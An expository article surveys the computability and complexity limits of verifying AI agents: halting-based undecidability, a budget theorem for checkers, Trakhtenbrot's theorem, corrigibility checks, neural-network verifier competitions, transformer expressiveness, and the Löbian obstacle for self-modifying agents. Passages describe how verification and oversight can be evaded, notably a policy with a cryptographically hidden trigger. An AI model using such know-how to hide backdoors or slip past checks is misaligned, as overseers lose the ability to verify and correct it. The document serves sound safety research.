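| What we know about the agent | Is its safety decidable? |
|---|---|
| It answers every message, and messages can have any length | No |
| It answers within a time that grows with the length of the message | No |
| It answers every message, and messages have at most L bits | Yes, by running it on every possible message |
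| It stops after at most T steps | Yes, by trying everything it could read in that time |
| It runs forever with at most m bits of memory | Yes, by exploring at most 2^m states |

In each case the verifier assumes the limit holds and does not test it. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program halts on every input, so Melo and colleagues are right that assurance that an agent will halt has to come from how the agent is built.

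Limiting the verifier's time instead of the agent's does not have the same effect. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a search in which a statistical model proposes candidates, such as inputs that might break a program, and a checker tests each one. Any fault the search finds is real. But if the search stops after a set number of candidates and reports that there is no fault, it always gives an answer. If the underlying question is undecidable, that report is therefore wrong for infinitely many programs, however well the model chooses candidates.

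Kang and Kim allow one exception, when a computable bound on the necessary search is known. Limits on the agent can supply such a bound. If an agent accepts L-bit inputs and stops after T steps, a verifier can complete the search by running the agent on each of the 2^L inputs for T steps.

### A program that uses up the checker's time

Melo and colleagues recognise that a finite limit is not enough, and ask for limits of about 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000, the number of states of a one-megabit memory. But 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24. A computer examining a billion cases per second would need 38 million years to get through that many, and a million such computers would need 38 years.

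A cleverer checker might avoid examining every case by reading the program's code. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that this can't work for every program. Fix a number of steps T, the budget, and ask whether a program opens the safe within its first T steps on input 0. One can always find out by running the program for T steps. Suppose that some checker D is always right about this question, for every program and every budget. For each T, one can write a program that contains its own text and does two things:

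1. It runs D on its own text with the budget T.
2. If D answers "permitted", it opens the safe. If D answers "forbidden", it stops without doing anything.

If D answers early enough for the program to act within the budget, D is wrong in both cases. A D that is always correct must therefore take so long that the budget runs out before the program can act. The safe is then still closed at step T, so D can correctly answer "permitted", though late.

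Suppose the program takes two steps to run each step of D, plus 100 steps to prepare and to act. With a budget of one million steps, D must take more than 499,950. In general, if running D inside another program slows D by a constant factor, D needs at least T/c steps for a large budget T, where c depends on D but not on T.

The program stays short because the budget appears in it only as a number. Doubling T adds one binary digit to the text but doubles the lower bound on D's time. So no always-correct checker can run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T. Pérez-Acle proves the same for confidentiality and response with a budget.

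The limit of T steps has to apply to the actual run as well as to the check. If nobody stops the program at step T, it will eventually receive the verdict "permitted" and open the safe.

The theorem implies that a checker that always finishes in much less time than the budget allows must err or abstain on some programs. It does not imply that checking is usually slow. For example, a checker can immediately certify any program whose text contains no operation that opens the safe.

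### Eight checkers on trial

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against programs that a generator had written to contradict it, using eight budgets that doubled from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget of T steps was right every time, and took T + 1 steps. It was also right on all 40 harmless test programs.

The other seven were wrong at every budget. Two ran the program for only part of the time, one for T/2 steps and one for √T. One searched the text for the forbidden operation, one judged by the program's length, one always permitted, one always forbade, and one tossed a coin. The checker that ran for T/2 steps answered after T/2 + 1 steps, and the program opened the safe at step T/2 + 3, still within the budget.

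The coin-tossing checker probably failed every time because the experiment used reproducible random numbers, so the program could repeat the toss. If the program could not have predicted the toss, the checker would presumably have been right about half the time.

The errors also differ in their consequences. When the checker that always forbids gives its verdict, the program does nothing, so the checker's only error is to refuse a harmless program. The checker that always permits lets the safe open. The trial shows that the construction works, but the results do not measure how often such programs occur, because each checker was paired with a program written to defeat it.

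### Sandboxes and small memories

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Running a program there for T steps and blocking the forbidden operation takes about T steps of work. By the budget theorem, an always-correct check of the code can't be faster than this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. If an office spends a tenth of a second checking each script, however long it lets scripts run, then for a long enough time limit the check must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

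If an agent runs for at most T steps on each L-bit message, certifying it in advance by running it on every possible message takes up to 2^L × T steps. Running it in a sandbox on each message as it arrives takes at most T steps per message. For 80-bit messages, only the second method is practical. However, the agent must meet the same conditions in the sandbox as outside, and it must not be able to escape. If the agent reads a web page, for example, the sandbox has to supply the page that the agent would find outside.

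The budget theorem also applies to questions without a time limit if the program is deterministic and has m bits of memory. Such a program has at most 2^m states on a given input. If it hasn't opened the safe within 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Checking 2^m steps therefore shows whether it will ever open the safe. At a billion steps per second, this takes 18 minutes for 40 bits, and each further bit doubles the time.

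Pérez-Acle combines the two results and concludes that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some program whose text has about m bits. But a program with a short text may need much more memory to run. This program has to run the checker, and Pérez-Acle does not show that it can do so within m bits of memory. The result therefore applies to checkers that must handle every program with a limit of 2^m steps, but it doesn't rule out a faster checker for programs that have only m bits of memory.

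Proving that no such checker exists would settle whether P equals PSPACE, a major question in complexity theory. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and PSPACE is the corresponding class for memory. Gumbau Mezquita treated the question as unsettled in June 2026.

Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker for m-bit programs needs at least m bits of memory, minus an amount that depends on the length of the checker's code. If it had less memory, an m-bit program could run the checker and do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

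Verifying a program with m bits of memory on one input takes about twice that memory, plus some room for the checker's own code. The checker simulates the program in m bits and counts its steps in another m. Melo and colleagues write that verifying a finite computer takes "a much larger computer", which is too pessimistic about memory, though the time needed is a real difficulty.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

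Gumbau Mezquita argues, against Melo and colleagues, that a restriction to finite, halting machines does not solve the problem of verifying alignment. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic. Sentences in this logic describe objects and their relations using "for every" and "there is", as in "for every agent there is a supervisor".

A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and a list of which relations hold between them. We can check whether a sentence is true in one finite structure by going through its objects. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is true in *all* finite structures. If a sentence is false in some finite structure, we can find that structure by trying those with one object, then two, and so on. But no procedure confirms all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

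The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Given a Turing machine, one writes a sentence that describes a complete record of its run. In this record, the time steps and tape cells are in order, the first step has the right starting configuration, each later step follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and the machine halts at some step. Any finite structure that makes the sentence true contains such a record, so such a structure exists exactly when the machine halts. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts.

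Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as hardware configurations and accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure. The paper argues that a general AI needs a guarantee covering all of them, because it may modify itself and we don't know which configuration will come next.

The theorem is correct, but it does not rule out deciding the safety of a system with fixed limits. The theorem covers finite structures of every size, whereas an engineer can set a maximum. That leaves finitely many structures to check, up to renaming the objects, but there may still be far too many. Ten objects and a single relation between pairs already allow 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30.

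The theorem also concerns an algorithm that must handle every sentence. For one design and one safety rule, a single proof may still cover all sizes, just as one can prove that a sorting method works for lists of any length.

Restricting the form of the sentences can also make the question decidable. Suppose a sentence mentions only relations, and each "for every" comes before any "there is". If the sentence is false in some structure, it is false in one with no more objects than the sentence has "for every"s. For example, "for every agent there is a supervisor" has one "for every", and it is false in a structure whose only object is an agent that doesn't supervise itself. Some simple safety rules have this form, but the sentences in Trakhtenbrot's proof do not.

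Gumbau Mezquita adds that even one finite structure can be too hard to check, and gives chess as an example. The game has about 10^44 positions, so perfect play is computable in principle, but no computer could examine them all. This is a good illustration of the difference between decidable and feasible, but the formal result behind it describes how effort grows in the worst case, so it doesn't establish how hard any particular system is to verify. The paper also infers from the assumption that P and PSPACE differ that the hardest cases have no sub-exponential procedure, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures.

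### A horizon for corrigible agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a time limit to one property, corrigibility. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or shut it down. In Nayebi's definition for agents that act in rounds, the agent shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with its off switch, doesn't increase the expected loss of human control, and creates only sub-agents that meet the same conditions. It pursues its task within these constraints.

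Nayebi spends most of the paper designing an agent that has this property by construction. The agent has five separate goals, with weights that put obedience and access to the off switch ahead of the task. But an attacker might overwrite these goals, so Nayebi also asks whether one can verify an arbitrary agent after such an attack. This is impossible without a time limit, by much the same reduction from the halting problem as for the mail agent.

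With a time limit, Nayebi describes a "decidable island". Its exact definition is as follows:

- The object to verify is an agent together with its environment. Their joint description has length n.
- The verifier chooses a horizon H, the number of interaction steps to inspect. H may be at most polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where ε (above 0 and at most 1) and δ (between 0 and 1/2) are privacy parameters.
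- The pair is in the class if the probability that the agent violates corrigibility within H steps is exactly zero.

Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can decide membership in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The algorithm receives only results with random noise added, which is meant to protect private data such as the model's weights and user logs.

If each step involves a limited amount of computation and finitely many random outcomes, membership is decidable, because one can check every possible run of H steps. The proof doesn't show that this can be done quickly. Its algorithm runs the agent many times, estimates how often the agent violates corrigibility, and answers "safe" if the estimate is below one quarter. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten would normally pass, even though it is not in the class. If the chance of a violation is one in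 a million per run, it takes about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one, and the definition allows chances far smaller than that.

Taking more samples is unlikely to repair the proof. Consider an agent that picks random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula and takes a forbidden action if they make the formula true. The agent is in the class exactly when no values make the formula true. A fast test for membership would therefore also determine whether a formula can be made true, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast test for that exists, even with randomness. If the formula has 100 variables and a single solution, the agent misbehaves about once in 10^30 runs.

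If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, a single run of H steps shows whether a violation occurs within those steps. If they are random, sampling can support a claim that the probability of a violation is small, but not that it is zero. For example, about 3,000 independent runs without a violation justify 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation per run is below one in a thousand.

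In both versions, the verdict covers only the first H steps. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, the length of typical tests in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. An agent could still break the rule at step H + 1, unless a counter like the one Melo and colleagues propose stops it at step H.

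## Neural networks and language-model agents: which theorem applies to them

Whether limits on input, time and memory make verification possible depends on what one wants to verify. When people talk about verifying an AI "model", they may mean any of four things:

- *The weights*, a file of numbers fixed by training.
- *One forward pass*, the calculation that turns one input into one output.
- *The model generating text*, a series of passes, each of which adds a token to the text that the next pass reads.
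- *The agent*, a program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools and files.

The answer changes from one to the next:

| What we want to verify | Is its behaviour decidable? |
|---|---|
| One pass of a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs | Yes |
| One pass of a transformer on texts of any length | Not in general |
| Text generation with unlimited steps and context | Not in general |
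| Text generation with a fixed context window and fixed precision | Yes, in principle |
| An agent whose files can grow without limit | Not in general |
| An agent with a fixed amount of memory | Yes, in principle |

The table leaves out the weights because a file of numbers has no behaviour until a program uses it. We can answer questions about the file itself, such as whether two copies are identical, by reading it. The other three objects may all use the same file, but a proof about a single pass does not automatically cover the agent.

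### Why a fixed network can be verified

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

If the inputs are real numbers, a verifier can't try them all. But on any input, each ReLU neuron is either active, and passes its total on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs 0. The list of active neurons is called an activation pattern. Among inputs that share a pattern, the output is a linear function of the input. If linear inequalities describe both the rule and the permitted inputs, a standard method called linear programming can determine whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule. A network with n neurons has at most 2^n patterns, so a verifier that checks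 each in turn is sound, complete and certain to stop.

However, 2^n grows very quickly. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that determining whether some input breaks a rule of this kind is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a procedure can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the activation pattern of an input that breaks the rule. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses the 2017 result to argue that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and fast.

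Turning a logical formula into a network shows where the difficulty comes from. The formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each variable. For this clause, one neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, two more neurons compute ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½), which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms. The rule "the output is always above 0" then fails exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so a fast verifier could also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied.

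### A network with two neurons

Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −2 and 3. Two neurons allow four patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | 1 to 3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None, since x would have to be below 0 and above 1 | – |

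Checking the three feasible patterns proves that f is at most 1.

A much faster method computes only the range of each neuron. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2, so their difference is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is correct but far too high, because the method treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. In fact, the first neuron reaches 3 only at x = 3, where the second is 2. The method is sound, since it never certifies a false bound, but it can't prove the true claim that f is at most 2.

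Splitting the input range proves the claim, because the same calculation gives upper bounds of 1, 2 and 2 on the pieces from −2 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. But splitting can't prove that f is at most 1, because the calculation gives 1 + w on any piece of width w to the right of 1, however small w is.

Another method replaces each neuron with straight lines that bound it. Between −2 and 3, ReLU(x) is at most 0.6x + 1.2, and ReLU(x − 1) is at least s(x − 1) for any slope s from 0 to 1. If we choose s = 0.6, the terms in x cancel and the upper bound on f is 1.8, which proves in one step that f is at most 2. Modern verifiers adjust such slopes automatically and split the problem into cases when the bounds are still too loose.

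### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a range of inputs, a rule for the output and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points if it proves the rule or finds an input that breaks it, scores nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters (weights and constants). The tool α,β-CROWN won that year.

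It won again in 2026, when it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
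| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Medium image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Each collision-avoidance network has 300 neurons, so it allows 2^300 (about 10^90) patterns. When researchers first verified these networks, some tasks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all of these tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. The competition also included 100 networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one. NP-completeness therefore doesn't prevent verifiers from solving many tasks of useful size.

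A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every task for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only about three-fifths of the tasks for transformers with fewer than 80,000. The tasks differed, however. Some of the VGG-16 tasks changed only one pixel, and a small change can leave most neurons fixed as active or inactive, so few patterns remain to check. One set of tasks includes networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function while leaving more neurons undetermined, which makes a property harder to verify without affecting whether the network has it.

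Another tool, ACT, reported that the rule held in all 200 transformer tasks. But the people who prepared the tasks had removed most of those with a known violation, so a tool that always answered "the rule holds" would also have scored well. On other tasks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers can check that input by running the network. They do not yet require a certificate when a tool reports that a rule holds, though they hope to eventually, so a bug in a verifier may go unnoticed. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks in the main track without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

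Most verifiers also use exact real arithmetic, while computers round. If an output lies very close to a limit, a network that was proved to obey a rule may break it when it runs. Different software may even give different results for the same network, because the order of additions affects the rounding.

These proofs also guarantee little about language. In the sentence tasks, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers made variants of a sentence with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing their numbers. The verifier then tried to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. It succeeded for 418 boxes and failed for 662. Even a successful proof doesn't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

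The networks in the competition are also tiny compared with language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers.

### A transformer that reads texts of any length

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers representing the token and its position, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from other positions, giving more weight to those with higher relevance scores.

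A single pass always ends and is quick to compute, but whether we can verify it depends on the length of the texts. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a whole text and accept or reject it, and asks whether a given transformer accepts any text. If "accept" stands for some forbidden output, the question is whether the transformer can ever produce that output.

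They prove that the question is undecidable for a class of such transformers by reducing a tiling problem to it. In the tiling problem, the first row has one tile, the second has two, and so on. Rules specify the first and last tiles and which tiles may be neighbours, and the problem is to decide whether any finite arrangement obeys them. No algorithm can do this for every set of rules, because a row of tiles can represent the tape of a Turing machine at one moment and the next row the tape one step later.

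Given a set of rules, Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer with four layers that reads a list of tiles:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its place in the list.
2. The third compares each tile with its neighbours, including the one in the same column of the next row.
3. The fourth accepts the list if every comparison succeeded.

The transformer therefore accepts at least one text exactly when a valid arrangement exists. As with the step-counting agent, the answer for each input is easy to compute, and the undecidability comes from having infinitely many possible inputs. The proof still works if the precision of the arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

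Setting a maximum text length is one of two restrictions that make the question decidable. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^1,200,000 texts of that length, which is too many to try them all.

The other restriction is fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits, as on real hardware. Attention can then distinguish only finitely many situations. If the transformer accepts a very long text, we can cut pieces out of the text and the transformer will still accept it. For transformers whose position information repeats at regular intervals, Sälzer and colleagues show that if the transformer accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size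 of the transformer. A verifier looking for an accepted text can therefore stop at that length.

The search may still be enormous. If the position information can take any form, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time using a certificate of exponential length. Such a problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only conjectured.

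The proofs of undecidability and hardness use "hardmax" attention, which ignores every position except those with the highest score. Language models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether these results hold for softmax, but their proof of decidability with fixed-width arithmetic covers both kinds of attention.

### Generating text step by step

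A transformer that answers immediately performs only a fixed number of layers of calculation. If standard conjectures hold, no such transformer can solve certain problems for inputs of every size, such as determining whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets. A transformer that can write intermediate tokens before answering, often called a *chain of thought*, can continue its calculation from one pass through the layers to the next.

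*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of any Turing machine with t intermediate tokens. Each token records one step of the machine, so the tape is stored only as a history of changes. To determine the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer must look back to the last time the machine wrote there.

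The obstacle is that attention computes averages rather than sums. If the machine is at position 6 after 12 steps, averaging its moves gives 6/12. If it returns to position 6 after 30 steps, the average is 6/30, so the averages for the two visits differ. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The transformer forms the vector (6/12, 1/12, −6/12, −1/12) on the first visit and (6/30, 1/30, −6/30, −1/30) on the second. Both vectors point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical and attention can match them.

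A transformer that can simulate a universal machine in this way is *Turing-complete*. If it can write as many tokens as it likes, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether it will ever produce a given word. But the proof makes several idealisations:

- The number of steps has no limit, and the transformer can always read everything it has written.
- The precision of its numbers grows with the length of the text, though only logarithmically.
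- Attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest.
- A position can't attend to itself, and normalisation can apply to selected parts of a vector, both of which differ slightly from the usual design.

Other proofs use different idealisations. Li and Wang's 2025 proof, which Agarwal also cites, keeps the precision fixed and lets the context window grow without limit. Every such proof needs some unlimited resource, because a machine with finitely many states can't simulate every Turing machine.

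The proofs also concern what an architecture can do with suitably chosen weights. They do not show that training produces such weights. A trained model may follow a calculation correctly for a thousand steps and then make a mistake, after which it no longer simulates the machine.

Agarwal concludes that language models with a fixed window and finite precision are not Turing-complete in the strict sense, and that NP-hardness is the result that applies to them. The first part is right. If such a model always picks the most likely token and drops the oldest text when its window is full, the contents of the window determine everything it will do next. Like any program with limited memory, it can therefore be verified in principle. (If it picks tokens at random, the verifier has to follow every possible choice.)

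However, NP-hardness may understate the difficulty for a model that writes for a very long time. The NP-hardness result applies to a single pass, where the input that causes a violation can serve as the certificate. A model that writes for a very long time resembles a program with m bits of memory, whose first violation may come only after about 2^m steps, so checking the violation by running the model could take far too long.

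### An agent with files and tools

An agent can save its notes in files and read them weeks later, so the context window no longer limits its memory. It may not need to simulate a computer in its own text either. If it can write and run a Python script, the interpreter supplies the universal computation. The model only has to write the script correctly, which is much easier than carrying out a million steps without a mistake.

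Every real agent is still finite. An assistant with one terabyte of storage, or 8 × 10^12 bits, has at most about 2^(8 × 10^12) states, not counting the model's own memory. The algorithm that explores them all would decide whether the assistant ever deletes the archive, but there are far too many states for anyone to run it.

Treating the agent as a general computer is useful when its memory is too large to explore, when it can rent more storage as it works, or when a guarantee must still hold after an upgrade. Programmers treat laptops the same way. They prove that a sorting program works for lists of any length instead of listing the laptop's states.

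An undecidability theorem about general computers does not make the question undecidable for the assistant with one terabyte. The budget theorem is more relevant to that assistant. It shows that an always-correct check of every script can take about as long as the scripts are allowed to run.

A finite model is better if the agent keeps no files, makes at most ten calls to the language model and takes one of five actions after each call. There are then fewer than ten million possible sequences of ten actions (5^10 = 9,765,625), and a verifier can check all of them against the rule without examining the weights. The check covers every text the model might produce, so it doesn't matter whether the model is Turing-complete.

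The same approach can work for a larger agent if nothing its scripts compute can trigger the forbidden action, as with the isolated interpreter. But if the rule is that every script must give the right answer, we have to predict what the scripts compute.

### Does verification become harder as systems grow?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verification fails when it matters most. As AI becomes more capable, its mistakes can do more damage, so society demands a lower error rate. According to Yao, checking the error rate also becomes exponentially harder.

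Yao measures a system's expressiveness by a number m, which in the main proofs is the number of input bits. The system can compute any yes-or-no function of those bits. To show that verification is hard, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and constructs a policy that acts catastrophically on any input that makes the formula false. The policy is therefore safe exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

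This argument is sound for the worst case, but Yao concludes too much from it. Showing from coNP-completeness that verification takes exponential time requires an additional assumption, stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ.

The range of error rates is a more serious problem. The proof works only for thresholds below 1/2^m, the error rate produced by a single false case among 2^m inputs, so any fixed threshold falls outside the proof once m is large enough. Yao says that the result covers practical thresholds such as one error in a million, but for that threshold m can be at most 19, and a computer can try all 524,288 inputs of 19 bits almost instantly.

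For larger systems, random testing can support a claim that the error rate is small, as it can for corrigible agents. A threshold of one in a million takes about three million tests without an error, whatever the size of the system. (Deciding exactly which side of the threshold a rate lies on can still be hard if the two are very close.)

Yao replies that a capable system with bad aims, or a person attacking it, may seek out the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, so tests on typical inputs may not be representative. This is a good reason to verify a system on all inputs, but it doesn't show that doing so is hard for a particular system. The theorem concerns the worst system in a class. For some systems that people use, such as the ACAS Xu networks, a verifier can cover every input in a range.

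Some evidence supports the general direction of Yao's claim, that larger networks can be harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report tests on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In one pair of networks, widening the layers raised the share of unfinished checks from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. In another pair it made almost no difference, with 1.3 per cent unfinished in both. These results do not show that the difficulty generally grows exponentially with network size.

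Yao also argues that safe systems are extraordinarily rare. There are 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions of m bits. If only one of them is safe, the safe fraction is 1/2^(2^m), or about 1 in 10^308 for m = 10. But this count does not follow from the formal definition of expressiveness, which refers to m separate inputs and so would allow only 2^m functions, or 1,024 for m = 10.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that only one function is safe. If a rule forbids the answer "yes" on one input and allows anything elsewhere, half of all functions are safe, and if it forbids "yes" on ten inputs, one in 1,024 is safe.

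Safe functions can be very rare without being hard to find, because nobody picks functions at random. Of the 2^(2^64) functions from 64 bits to one bit, only one correctly reports whether a number is even, yet a beginner can program it. Training doesn't pick functions at random either. For one of the image classifiers trained for verification, a verifier proved that 66 per cent of test images keep their correct label under any small change to their pixels. A random function would almost never achieve this.

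Yao supports the argument with an experiment on 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, of which 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability of at most 1 per cent. None of the 50,000 was trained, so the experiment doesn't measure how often training produces a safe policy.

Another of Yao's theorems states that robustly safe ReLU networks have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen set of weights would have zero probability of being safe. The two-neuron network is a counterexample. Suppose an output above 2 is catastrophic and inputs lie between −2 and 3. The network's highest output is 1, and it stays below 1.2 if we change every weight and constant by up to 0.01. A whole region of weights around the original ones is therefore safe, and its measure is greater than zero. Yao's proof assumes that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, which is true only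 of networks already at the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Yao's most worrying construction is a policy with a hidden trigger protected by cryptography. The policy behaves well unless it receives a secret input, which someone who can only query it has no realistic chance of finding. A developer can also read the weights, but that may not help if they contain only a scrambled form of the secret that is easy to check an input against but hard to reverse. Such a system would be hard to verify because someone designed it that way, so developers have reason to control how a system is built and trained as well as inspect the result.

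## Agents that change themselves or build successors

An AI that rewrites its own code or builds a successor takes over the developer's task of controlling how the next system is made, and it may have to verify an agent as capable as itself. One safeguard is to let it make a change only if it can prove the change is safe. But a proof system can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, so an agent that follows this rule may have to reject successors that are just as safe as it is.

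### What a proof system cannot prove

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough that a program can check whether a text is a valid proof. Two standard examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

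In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about any consistent formal system T that includes PA:

- *First incompleteness theorem:* there is a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.
- *Second incompleteness theorem:* T does not prove the sentence "T is consistent".

For the first theorem, Gödel constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it could also confirm that this proof exists, so it would prove "T proves G" and contradict itself. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G, which makes G true. If T is sound, it doesn't refute G either. (A different sentence, found later, covers systems that are consistent but not sound.)

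The second theorem follows because part of this argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it can't.

We can use the second theorem to build a mail agent that is safe but that T can't prove safe. The agent checks whether each message is the text of a proof in T that 0 = 1. If so, it deletes the archive, and otherwise it sends a harmless reply. If T is consistent, no such proof exists, so the agent never deletes anything. But T can prove that the agent's safety is equivalent to T's consistency. If T could also prove the agent safe, it would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out for a consistent T.

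As with Pérez-Acle's rulebooks, adding the axiom "T is consistent" gives a stronger system that proves this mail agent safe, but there is another agent whose safety the stronger system can't prove. Anyone who trusts T's proofs already has good reason to believe the mail agent is safe, but an agent that accepts only proofs in T can't use that reason.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general theorem. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, where □φ is the sentence "T proves φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it already proves.

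The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let T* be the system T with the extra axiom "φ is false".
2. T* then proves that T has no proof of φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
3. Adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction exactly when T proves φ. T* has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this to "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats. Suppose mail agent A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A considers handing over to B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The natural argument for approving B is that B acts only when T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so B's actions will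 be safe.

A can't complete this argument in T. T proves that deleting the archive is unsafe, so to show that B won't delete it, A must prove that T contains no proof that deletion is safe. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, so A would have to prove that T is consistent. A therefore can't approve B this way, even though B follows A's own rule, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

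Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests better actions. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback, and if the proof is invalid, the agent uses the fallback. For the agent to approve a successor of the same design by the natural argument, T would have to prove that any action with such a proof is in fact at least as good as the successor's fallback. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as that fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

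If only a few situations can arise, the agent can avoid the obstacle by running the successor in each of them. Any proof the successor finds is a proof in T, so the agent can use it directly. But the agent would then have to do all its successor's thinking in advance, and a faster successor would bring little benefit. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in requiring that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do, and calls this requirement the "Vingean Principle".

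### The danger of too much trust

If the agent instead used a system whose axioms state that the system's own proofs are reliable, including proofs that use those axioms, then by Löb's theorem the system would prove every statement, including that any successor is safe.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so it is fine to wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

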